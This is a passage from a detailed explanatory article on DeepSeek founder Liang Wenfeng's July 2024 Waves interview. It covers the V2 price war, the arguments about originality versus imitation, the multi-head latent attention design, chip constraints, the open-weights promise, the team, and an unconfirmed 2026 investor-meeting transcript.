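# Liang Wenfeng's July 2024 interview with Waves on DeepSeek, open source and AGI timelines

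## The interview and the company in July 2024

Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋) is the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company, and a co-founder of High-Flyer (幻方), the hedge fund that financed it. On 17 July 2024 Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, published a long interview with him. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released its DeepSeek-V2 model at a price so low that China's largest internet companies cut theirs. Liang explained that price to Waves and argued that Chinese AI could not follow the United States forever. He also promised DeepSeek would not go closed source, and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people can, might come in two, five or ten years. He seldom speaks to the press. In January 2025 Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* counted two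 media interviews by him, both with Waves.

DeepSeek makes language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They process text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one, and companies usually charge by the million tokens. Training a model and running it are separate expenses. In training, many chips process an enormous amount of text while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power (compute) per request than training does, but every request adds to the expense.

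The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access, often through an API that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anyone may download an open model's weights and run them. Liang calls this open source, and he includes publishing the methods but usually not the training data.

### A hedge fund with ten thousand chips

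Liang told Waves that he grew up in the 1980s in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school. Money was easy to make there in the 1990s, and parents who came to the house believed studying was useless, but a generation later they had changed their minds. According to Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, he entered Zhejiang University at 17 and received a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010. After university, according to Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the first of the two Waves interviews, he shut himself away in a cheap rented flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in several fields before succeeding in finance.

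Liang and several university friends founded High-Flyer in 2015, though *Liang Wenfeng* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates the investment partnership itself to February 2016. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which uses computer-run mathematical models to choose its trades. Its team was local, while nearly all of China's other leading quant funds had founders with experience at American or European hedge funds. According to Lazarus, its portfolio had passed $13.79 billion by the end of 2021. Regulatory crackdowns and losses followed, and in January 2025 it reportedly still managed about $8 billion.

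Liang described to Yu a progression from a single graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are well suited to the calculations used in AI, and Nvidia makes the leading ones. High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on its first large computer, Firefly I, which had 1,100 GPUs. Two years later it put 1 billion yuan into Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. According to the business outlet Caijing Eleven, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs at the time of the 2023 interview.

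Liang attributed the purchases mainly to curiosity about how far AI could go, and said that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. This is his own later account, but it fits what a business partner told the *Financial Times*, in a passage that Lazarus quotes. The partner said Liang talked about a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models but could not explain its purpose beyond calling it a "game change". The timing mattered because the US government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, as UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* recounts, and High-Flyer already had its stock.

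In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would work on AGI, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. Liang had talked to venture capitalists but found them unsuitable because they wanted products soon so that they could sell their stakes. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its own research budget instead. In July 2024 Liang still had no short-term plan to raise money, and told Waves that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. It is uncertain how many chips DeepSeek could use by then. The company acknowledged the 10,000 A100s, while ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel of more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation.

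### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. Waves gave its inference cost as 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventh of the figure for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth of the figure for GPT-4 Turbo. The 1 yuan is better read as a price, since Liang said DeepSeek charged slightly above cost.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese startup, cut prices five days later. Liang did not count this as a real response because Zhipu had cut the price of an entry-level product and still charged a lot for models comparable to V2. He said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to properly follow, by cutting its flagship model to DeepSeek's price, and that the other large companies then followed. Waves named these as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The press began calling DeepSeek the Pinduoduo of AI, after the discount shopping company.

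Waves suggested that DeepSeek had become the industry's catfish, Chinese business slang for a newcomer that stirs up a sluggish field. Liang answered that it had done so only by accident. He said the price was low because research on the next generation of models had already brought costs down, in part through a memory-saving design called multi-head latent attention, and because he thought everyone should be able to afford AI. His rule was neither to subsidise nor to make exorbitant profits.

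Liang also said he had not expected rivals to match DeepSeek's price, because their models cost much more to run and they would be selling at a loss. If he was right about the costs, DeepSeek was making money during the price war it had started, while the companies that joined were losing money. Waves took the same view and wrote that DeepSeek was profitable, but neither Waves nor Liang gave cost figures for DeepSeek or its rivals.

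### Publication and translation

Yu Lili wrote the July 2024 piece and Liu Jing (刘旌) edited it, as with the May 2023 interview. It opens with an admiring introduction, followed by five parts on the price war, originality and imitation, money and innovation, DeepSeek's young staff, and business habits left over from the internet era. Yu presses Liang on several points, chiefly how a company that gives its inventions away can protect itself, but the article includes no outside critic, and nobody checks his insider's account of DeepSeek.

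The interview is securely dated to 17 July 2024, though two English versions give different times. Cosmia Nebula, who translated both interviews, gives 02:01, while Yu's *Unveiling DeepSeek* (2024), which a user posted on GitHub in February 2025, gives 09:01. The seven-hour gap is probably the difference between British summer time and Chinese time. If so, Nebula's date for the first interview, 23 May 2023 at 22:50, would be the morning of 24 May in China.

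ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an annotated English translation of the interview in late 2024, when DeepSeek was still obscure. Waves had written that V2 made the company famous, but Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, and technology shares fell around the world. Reporters looking for the founder's views had almost nothing to quote except the interview. Fortune (2025) reproduced his remarks on belief and daring at length, and MR Online published another translation.

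The translations by ChinaTalk, Nebula and the GitHub user agree with the Chinese text of 暗涌 (Waves) on two much-quoted answers, the promise not to go closed source and the AGI forecast, but some of them contain errors elsewhere. Liang said that OpenAI is no god and 不可能一直冲在前面, "cannot possibly stay out in front for ever". ChinaTalk weakens this to "won't necessarily always be at the forefront". It translates the same word, 不可能, at full strength in his statement that Chinese AI cannot follow for ever. In the last part, Waves asks whether a weak economy will suppress 原创式创新 (original innovation), the interview's central term, which ChinaTalk translates as "basic research".

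Liang said the best Chinese work was behind the best work abroad in efficiency, but Nebula's wording, "compared to the best domestic or foreign level", makes the comparison unclear. ChinaTalk's list of the people who built V2 omits that the doctoral students were interns. The GitHub version gives High-Flyer "tens of thousands" of A100s, but the Chinese, 万张, means ten thousand.

Some of the distortion goes the other way. Waves quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, as saying that DeepSeek had hired a group of unfathomable geniuses, and Liang replied that it had no such people. Nebula traced the quote to Clark's original phrase, "inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA", which refers to Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Liang was therefore denying something broader than Clark had claimed. The research firm SemiAnalysis had called the V2 paper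 probably the year's best for the information and detail it shared, which Waves shortened to possibly the best paper of the year.

### The transcript of May 2026

The other long record of Liang's views is much less reliable. On 20 May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors for the first time, he held a meeting with them, online according to The Low Down (2026). Li Lei and Wen Menghua (李蕾 and 温梦华, 2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"), report that Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour. His remarks circulated privately for weeks. On 22 July, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"; elsewhere, 2026) printed 52 of them, collected from several sources, with a warning that the wording might differ slightly from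 the original. A PDF that purported to record the whole meeting was circulating at about the same time. On 23 July the business site Huxiu published its text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting"; 虎嗅网, 2026), with an editor's note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), Yao Yun (姚赟, 2026) examined the file. Somebody compiled it on 16 July by transcribing an audio recording with speech-recognition software and tidying the result with an AI system. According to a note at the front, names and numbers may be wrong. At one point the speaker discusses the price of a model called "DDCP", which is probably a garbled name. There are no speaker labels, so readers have to infer from context whether Liang or an investor is talking. Yao adds that the tidying may have made loose talk more consistent than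 it was. Yao searched for the recording inside and outside China and did not find it.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the document. It did not answer Li and Wen's questions, and Bloomberg's reporters, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify the text. Feng (2026) had no official confirmation either, and on 22 October EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as unconfirmed. A DeepSeek insider told 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026) ("Has the leak of the meeting minutes affected DeepSeek's funding?") that outside reports were "not credible", but this was a response to stories that the leak had halted a new funding round, not a denial of the document.

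There is fair evidence that the record is genuine. An unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek told Li and Wen that the contents were authentic. On 22 May, two months before the leak, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation, which is the main theme of the PDF. People familiar with the second funding round told Fan and Li that DeepSeek suspended it partly because the online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. This suggests that the leak was real, although a forgery might have frustrated him just as much.

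In the PDF, the speaker defends a sixfold profit, at which new equipment pays for itself in ten months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites an analysis DeepSeek published in February 2025, which put the margin on R1's API at 545%, or income of nearly six and a half times cost. The two figures are close, though a forger could have looked up the published one. Both are far above the slight profit that Liang claimed for V2 in 2024.

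Many Chinese readers gave too much weight to how much the speaker sounds like Liang. As Yao points out, his manner is well known from the two Waves interviews, and readers are less likely to doubt a text that matches it so well. It is fairly safe to attribute a general position to him if it appears in the PDF, in elsewhere's list and in press reports from May, but not a chip count or a date that appears only in the PDF.

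## Original work and imitation

In 2024, people in Chinese technology often said the country's AI was one or two years behind America's. Liang told Waves that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

Liang's distinction between original work and imitation concerns where a lab's methods come from. A Chinese lab can match an American model quickly by copying, so a short lag does not mean its methods are original. A shortage of compute is a separate problem, since it can hold back a lab with original ideas as badly as any other. Liang did not deny that China was strong in applications, the products companies build on technology developed elsewhere, but he thought Chinese companies had grown used to making money that way while others did the inventing.

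### The follower argument

Liang began with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the Chinese were used to it "falling out of the sky". They could lie at home for 18 months, and better hardware and software would arrive. He said they were now treating the scaling law, the finding that language models improve predictably with more compute and data, the same way. But he said generations of people in a Western-led technical community had worked to produce these advances, and China had hardly taken part.

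This shows that somebody has to do original research, but not that China must. Most countries use research they contributed little to. Liang gave a moral reason for China to contribute, which was that a richer China should not ride free, and a practical one, which was access to information. He said Nvidia leads because the community around it has a roadmap and can see the next generation of technology coming, while many Chinese chip projects struggle because they lack such a community and get only second-hand information.

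Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* includes an example of this from Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, who spoke at a panel in January 2026. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him what models would look like in three years, the time it takes to bring out a chip, and whether to keep betting on transformers, the standard design for language models. Lin did not dare commit to an answer. Betting on transformers turned out to be right, and he regrets the missed opportunity.

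The point about information is weaker for models than for chips. Liang said technology has no secrets and copying only takes time and money. On the same panel, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said Chinese teams quickly reproduce a technical path once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes do better, as with electric cars. But a company that copies published work may be copying something old. Most Chinese companies in 2024 were using the structure of Meta's Llama models, and Liang estimated that this structure was two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and inference cost.

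He also said that China lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to innovate. He did not think it lacked capital, since ByteDance and Tencent made large profits. Yao largely agreed. He said Chinese researchers all take up a method once it is proven but work much less on uncertain areas such as long-term memory, and he praised DeepSeek for not chasing benchmark scores. Lin blamed a shortage of compute. He estimated that America had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said that OpenAI and others used much of theirs for next-generation research while Chinese companies used most of theirs for current products. If he is right, some of what Liang took for timidity was a sensible response to having few chips, because a lab with less compute can run fewer experiments that might fail.

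Liang concluded that some people in China had to work at the technical frontier. There is a good commercial case against doing so because, as Waves pointed out, a new generation of models arrives every few months, and a company can let others pay for the failures while it concentrates on applications. Asked about Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist who trusts the market in such matters, Liang granted that Zhu was consistent but thought his approach suited companies that wanted to make money fast. He also accepted that copying Llama was reasonable for anyone who wanted to get a product out. His argument for original work therefore applies only to companies that want AGI or want China to lead.

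Following still has drawbacks. Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". He adds that costs fall steeply once an open model can do a given task. A follower can do well by selling last year's abilities cheaply, while customers who need the newest ones pay the leader. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he calls the long-term outlook more a question of economics than of ability.

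### The fourfold estimate

Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs might need four times the compute of the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought weaker model structure and training dynamics, meaning how well a model learns as training goes on, might double the compute they needed. They might also get half as much out of their data, so they would need twice as much of it, which would double the compute again.

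The compute for a training run is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the work done on each, so doubling both quadruples the compute. The increase would be smaller if the two weaknesses overlapped, for instance if better training dynamics also helped a model learn more from each token. Liang gave no measurements. By his figures, 10,000 chips in a Chinese lab would do the work of 2,500 in the best foreign lab, before allowing for any difference in the chips.

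DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, offers a partial check. It is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many small networks of which only a few run for each token. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which Liang co-wrote, puts its training compute at 250 billion calculations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a model the American company Meta had released five months earlier. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 used about a tenth of the compute. It did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

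But Meta was not the best foreign lab. SemiAnalysis gives composite scores of 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 94.1 for V3, but OpenAI has not published the compute it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fourfold gap had closed. DeepSeek had at least overtaken the models that other Chinese companies were copying. It did so partly with borrowed ideas. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that the mixture of experts already existed, and that DeepSeek's contribution was to divide the experts more finely and keep some of them running for every token.

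### Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) is a better test of originality because DeepSeek introduced it. Waves wrote that MLA cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount.

For each new token, every layer of a language model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. In a process called attention, the layer compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens to find which of them matter, then blends their values accordingly. Large models run many copies of this process side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store grows with every token, which limits how long a text the model can handle and how many users a chip can serve at once.

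V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and 128 in each value. Standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, while MLA stores 576.

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of the token by a matrix that compresses it to 512 numbers, the latent vector. This is the main thing it stores.
2. Two further matrices could expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads. While it generates text, the software does not need to do this. Comparing a query q with an expanded key Uc gives the same result as comparing Uᵀq with the latent vector c, so the software merges the matrix U into the one that produces the queries. It merges the matrix for the values into the output step.
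3. The model also has to keep track of word order. The usual method rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, but here the rotation would come between the two matrices and prevent the merger. DeepSeek put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

The total of 576 is 1.8% of 32,768. V3 has 61 layers and stores each number in two bytes, so it uses 70,272 bytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues report. A text of 128,000 tokens would take about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

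The interview's range of 5–13% is higher because the saving depends on the number of heads. In Wang and Kantarcioglu's formula for V2, MLA stores 4.5 times the size of one head per layer, while standard attention stores twice the head size multiplied by the number of heads. MLA's storage as a fraction of standard attention's is therefore 2.25 divided by the number of heads. This is 1.8% for 128 heads, and between 5% and 13% for an ordinary model with roughly 17 to 45 heads. The V2 paper's trials gave 14% for a small model and 4% for a large one, which match the formula's results for 16 and 56 heads.

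The same paper also claimed a cut of 93.3%, though *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer*, a video on MLA, notes that the paper does not fully explain the method. The figure compares V2 with DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, and it can be reproduced by including a second saving, from storing each number in about 6 bits. At 6 bits each, V2's 34,560 numbers per token take up 6.7% of the space of the older model's 194,560 at 16 bits.

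Comparing DeepSeek's attention design with standard attention overstates its advantage over rivals, because they had already moved away from standard attention. Many used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

| Model | Attention design | Memory per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, hypothetical | Standard | 3,998 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 KB |
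| Qwen 2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 328 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA | 70 KB |

MLA saved a factor of about five to seven compared with designs in real use. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the factor at 2.7 to 4.7 for a different set of models, though its authors had trouble implementing MLA and could not show the benefit in their own tests. An AI researcher told Waves that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention before DeepSeek. This was an exaggeration, since grouped-query attention dates from 2023 and a simpler related method from 2019.

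DeepSeek's advance was to save more memory without the loss of quality that those designs brought. DeepSeek even reported better results than standard attention, which surprised Wang and Kantarcioglu because compression should lose information. They suspect the separate position key is responsible, but DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates its effect.

Other labs have since adopted MLA. *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Chinese models Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3, from Moonshot, and LongCat-Flash, from the delivery company Meituan. Kimi-K3 uses MLA in 24 layers and another design in 69. The paper, from Nvidia, also shrinks the MLA store about threefold again without reducing average accuracy on nine benchmarks. *MLAfication* (2026) describes how to convert models to MLA after training. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, MLA is harder to build and serve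 than grouped-query attention but becomes more attractive as models get larger and texts get longer. DeepSeek itself has moved to a newer hybrid design in V4, as *Primers • DeepSeek V4* describes.

The leading American labs do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them uses MLA. But competitors and the world's main chip maker have built on this DeepSeek idea, which is what Liang meant by contributing. He told Waves that V2 was quite ordinary among the innovations that appear in the United States every day, and that it surprised people in Silicon Valley because DeepSeek was Chinese.

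### Accusations of copying outputs

A developer cannot get a design like MLA by questioning a rival's chatbot, but it can get training data that way. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which cheaply transfers some of the second model's ability. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, against its terms of use, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models, partly to collect examples of reasoning. It accused Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of much larger operations.

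DeepSeek had replied to the earlier charge in September 2025, in exchanges with the reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3, the model underlying R1, had been trained on web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. That would explain why V3 sometimes told users it was ChatGPT, which critics had taken as a sign of distillation.

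Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with DeepSeek, have not released the account records, and DeepSeek has not released its training data. If Anthropic's number is right, it is tiny compared with all of V3's training text, but not compared with the examples that taught V3 to follow instructions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts those at 1.5 million, ten times Anthropic's number. DeepSeek also had a motive. In the unconfirmed transcript of May 2026, available on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, the speaker says DeepSeek cannot afford to pay for data labelling on the American scale and that half of its core researchers label data themselves.

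If the accusations are true, DeepSeek imitated others in its data while doing original work on its architecture. Liang's contrast between original work and imitation fits individual methods better than whole companies.

### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements of the gap compare open models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of benchmarks and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

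Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, which is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report also put Chinese models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results deserve more weight because developers cannot train for questions they have not seen. 4o4-ai quotes Lambert as saying that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. But he was surprised that the closed labs' advantage in compute had not widened the gap.

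DeepSeek no longer leads the Chinese labs. Readers commenting on *How far behind are open models?* estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was five months behind some American models and eight or nine months behind others. Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better in October. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on another index from the testing company Raschka relies on, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

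Both skilled imitators and original researchers with far fewer chips would be expected to lag by a steady few months, so these measurements cannot show whether the gap Liang called the real one, between original work and imitation, has narrowed. The spread of MLA is better evidence that it has, since Moonshot now builds on a Chinese invention as well as American ones.

### Chips and money

Liang told Waves that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money, and by then the US had recently tightened its export rules. After the first restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips. A year later, the US government banned its sale to China too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Zhao and colleagues describe how its engineers designed the model around the hardware's limits. The restrictions were thus one reason for the work on efficiency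 that made DeepSeek well known.

In the Gelonghui transcript, the speaker attributes all the visible differences between China and the United States, in talent, models and applications, to compute. The speaker says Chinese researchers are as able as American ones but learn less because they can run fewer experiments. This explanation leaves little room for Liang's 2024 view that China lacked confidence and organisation. The speaker may have stressed compute because the audience were investors whose money would go largely on chips.

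Capital also has a larger role in the transcript than in the interview. The speaker attributes the shortage of compute to both the difficulty of buying chips and lower Chinese investment. He would gladly spend all the new funds on chips within six months, but does not expect to find enough at a reasonable price. Even 50 billion yuan, he says, would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. Chips were therefore the immediate limit, and money would have become the next one if the embargo had ended. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand, which also points to a shortage of compute.

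The transcript is inconsistent about the size of the lag. Within a single answer, the speaker puts China 12 months behind, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and then, "simply put", two years. He settles on one to two years with a twentieth of America's compute, and hopes to cut the time to six or even three months. Faulty speech recognition may explain some of the inconsistency, but the lag does not look like a measured figure. Using a twentieth of the compute also does not mean that Chinese methods had gone from four times less efficient to twenty times more, because anyone can match a model with less compute a year or two later, when methods have improved and the leader has shown what works.

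The speaker in the transcript says DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than the big internet companies do because it can buy some "non-compliant" cards. This remark bears directly on the export rules, but the speaker does not specify whose rules the cards would violate, and the transcript is poor evidence of a breach.

The speaker expects the embargo to backfire on Nvidia. While Chinese companies could buy its chips, they had little reason to struggle with domestic ones, which had much less software. Now they have no choice, and AI systems that write code and a programming language called TileLang make the missing software much easier to produce. He predicts that within a year people will see that software is no longer an obstacle. If so, the embargo will have helped create the technical community that Liang said Chinese chip makers lacked. Production would remain a problem, probably for several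 years. He says Huawei had offered DeepSeek 16,000 of its new 950 chips, but training a model on the largest American scale would take 200,000.

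## Open source and the team behind it

DeepSeek described MLA in its V2 paper, so any competitor could use the design. Waves pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open to closed source, and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied in ChinaTalk's translation. He thought it more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. He set no conditions or end date on the promise, which covered the weights, papers and published methods that DeepSeek was already giving away.

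### What DeepSeek has released

DeepSeek has since released the weights of each main generation of its language models, including V3, R1, V4 and V4.1. The licences have become more permissive. V2 and the first version of V3 came with DeepSeek's own licence. According to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*, it gives users free and permanent rights but forbids some uses, such as harming minors or automating decisions that affect people's legal rights. Anyone who builds on the model must impose the same restrictions on their own users.

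DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence for free software. It allows commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as the copyright and licence notices stay in place (ConductAtlas, *DeepSeek Model License*, 2026). V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has the same licence. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists an updated version among October's new open models. DeepSeek may release future models less automatically, since on 3 December it published a policy that sets conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

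Alibaba, by contrast, launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. In early December it opened the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, TechNode reports. Alibaba can win users with small open models while it sells access to its best one. In the May 2026 transcript, the speaker says DeepSeek does not do this and runs the same model for customers that it releases. He sees no advantage in closing a model and says one competitor, whose name is redacted, seems forced to publish. But he says only that DeepSeek's strongest model will "probably" (可能) be open as well, which is weaker than the 2024 promise.

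### The team as a moat

Waves also asked how a business could give its inventions away and still keep competitors from taking its customers. Liang answered that secrecy protects a disruptive technology only for a while, since others were catching up with OpenAI even though its models were closed source. He thought the lasting value was in the team, whose members learn from the work and form an organisation that can keep inventing. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. Researchers enjoy seeing others build on their ideas, and a company that contributes earns respect, which helps it recruit. UTS adds that open models attract outside users and contributors, who help improve them.

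The weakest step is the claim that a company loses nothing by publishing. Liang had pointed out that copying takes time and money, and a published paper reduces both. Moonshot has built on MLA, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro is now ahead of DeepSeek's models. A company that depended on selling the best model would consider this a serious loss, but a company that wants AGI more than market share loses little by publishing. Liang had said that providing cloud services was not DeepSeek's main goal, and the speaker in the transcript is willing to help Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu reproduce DeepSeek's results.

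Liang told Waves that the people behind V2 were mostly new graduates of leading universities, doctoral interns in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. None had come back from abroad. He hired for passion and curiosity, and said many of his staff had unusual backgrounds. He said the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

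Liang assigned no fixed roles. Anyone could ask colleagues to join a project or use the training chips without approval, and managers directed resources to an idea once it showed promise. MLA began when a young researcher reviewed how attention mechanisms had developed and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, provides an outside check. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, to look up the 223 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only belonged to Chinese institutions, while 49 had been affiliated with an American one. They also argue that the team was more experienced than people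 thought. The 31 researchers who worked on all five papers had a median h-index of 10, meaning a typical member had ten papers with at least ten citations each. The median for researchers credited on a comparable OpenAI document was 6.

The study supports Liang's general description, since most of the authors had trained entirely in China. It gives no separate figures for V2, so it does not show whether anyone on that team had returned from abroad.

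Its evidence of foreign experience is also doubtful. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet, so a database can easily merge their records. The study shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, which does not fit other accounts of his career. It lists Wang Bingxuan among those who stayed in America, although Wang worked at DeepSeek until late 2025. It credits the researchers with an average of 61 publications each, an implausible number for a team of recent graduates. Its citation counts probably include DeepSeek's own papers, which would favour the 31 people who worked on all of them.

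### Departures and hierarchy

If DeepSeek's moat is its team, competitors can hire it away. PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) ("Nobody leaves DeepSeek to start a company") names several researchers who left between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli left to run Xiaomi's AI lab, Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent, Ruan Chong joined the self-driving company DeepRoute, and Guo Daya joined ByteDance. But PEdaily finds that turnover among core researchers was not especially high, based on the lists of contributors to DeepSeek's papers.

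Guo's departure is hard to reconcile with Liang's account of how DeepSeek works. Zegart and Johnston count Guo among the 18 core contributors to R1 and the 31 people who worked on all five papers. According to 超聚焦's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* (2026) ("DeepSeek has handed its product department to a quant trader"), Guo wanted to work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents had low priority at DeepSeek, and ByteDance offered ample resources. Researchers may have been free to use chips for an experiment, but this did not guarantee support for a new research direction.

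The speaker in the transcript calls the team's stability DeepSeek's greatest core interest, and perhaps its only one. If nobody leaves, he says, the company is certain to reach AGI, and any other setback can only delay it. He also calls stability the biggest risk, but says the first funding round greatly reduced that risk because employees received valuable share options. In 2024 Liang had said that many of his staff cared more about research than money. The speaker still believes this of most employees, but he relies on the options to keep the most senior ones.

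By 2026 the informal organisation was also under strain. The speaker says assigned work, such as preparing V4 for release, should take up no more than half of an employee's time, leaving the rest for exploration. But he also says some departments now need a strict hierarchy, without which many things could not move forward. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* that DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) describes rapid recruitment in October.

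DeepSeek was no longer hiring only new graduates. In May, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported that Cui Tianyi, a former engineer at the American trading firm Jane Street, had joined the team that builds the software that turns a model into an agent. In October, DeepSeek combined this team with three others in a product department and put Cui in charge. The research side stayed flat. In November, PEdaily still described it as having roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else, with no overtime and no formal performance targets.

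### What an open model can charge

The transcript adds a commercial argument that Liang did not make in 2024. The speaker thinks AI might eventually make up a tenth of the economy, far too much for one company to keep. A company that aims for 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share is too small to sustain a business. Feng identifies this restraint as the core of Liang's strategy. This argument alone supports low prices, which a closed company could also charge, but the speaker uses an example to link it to open weights.

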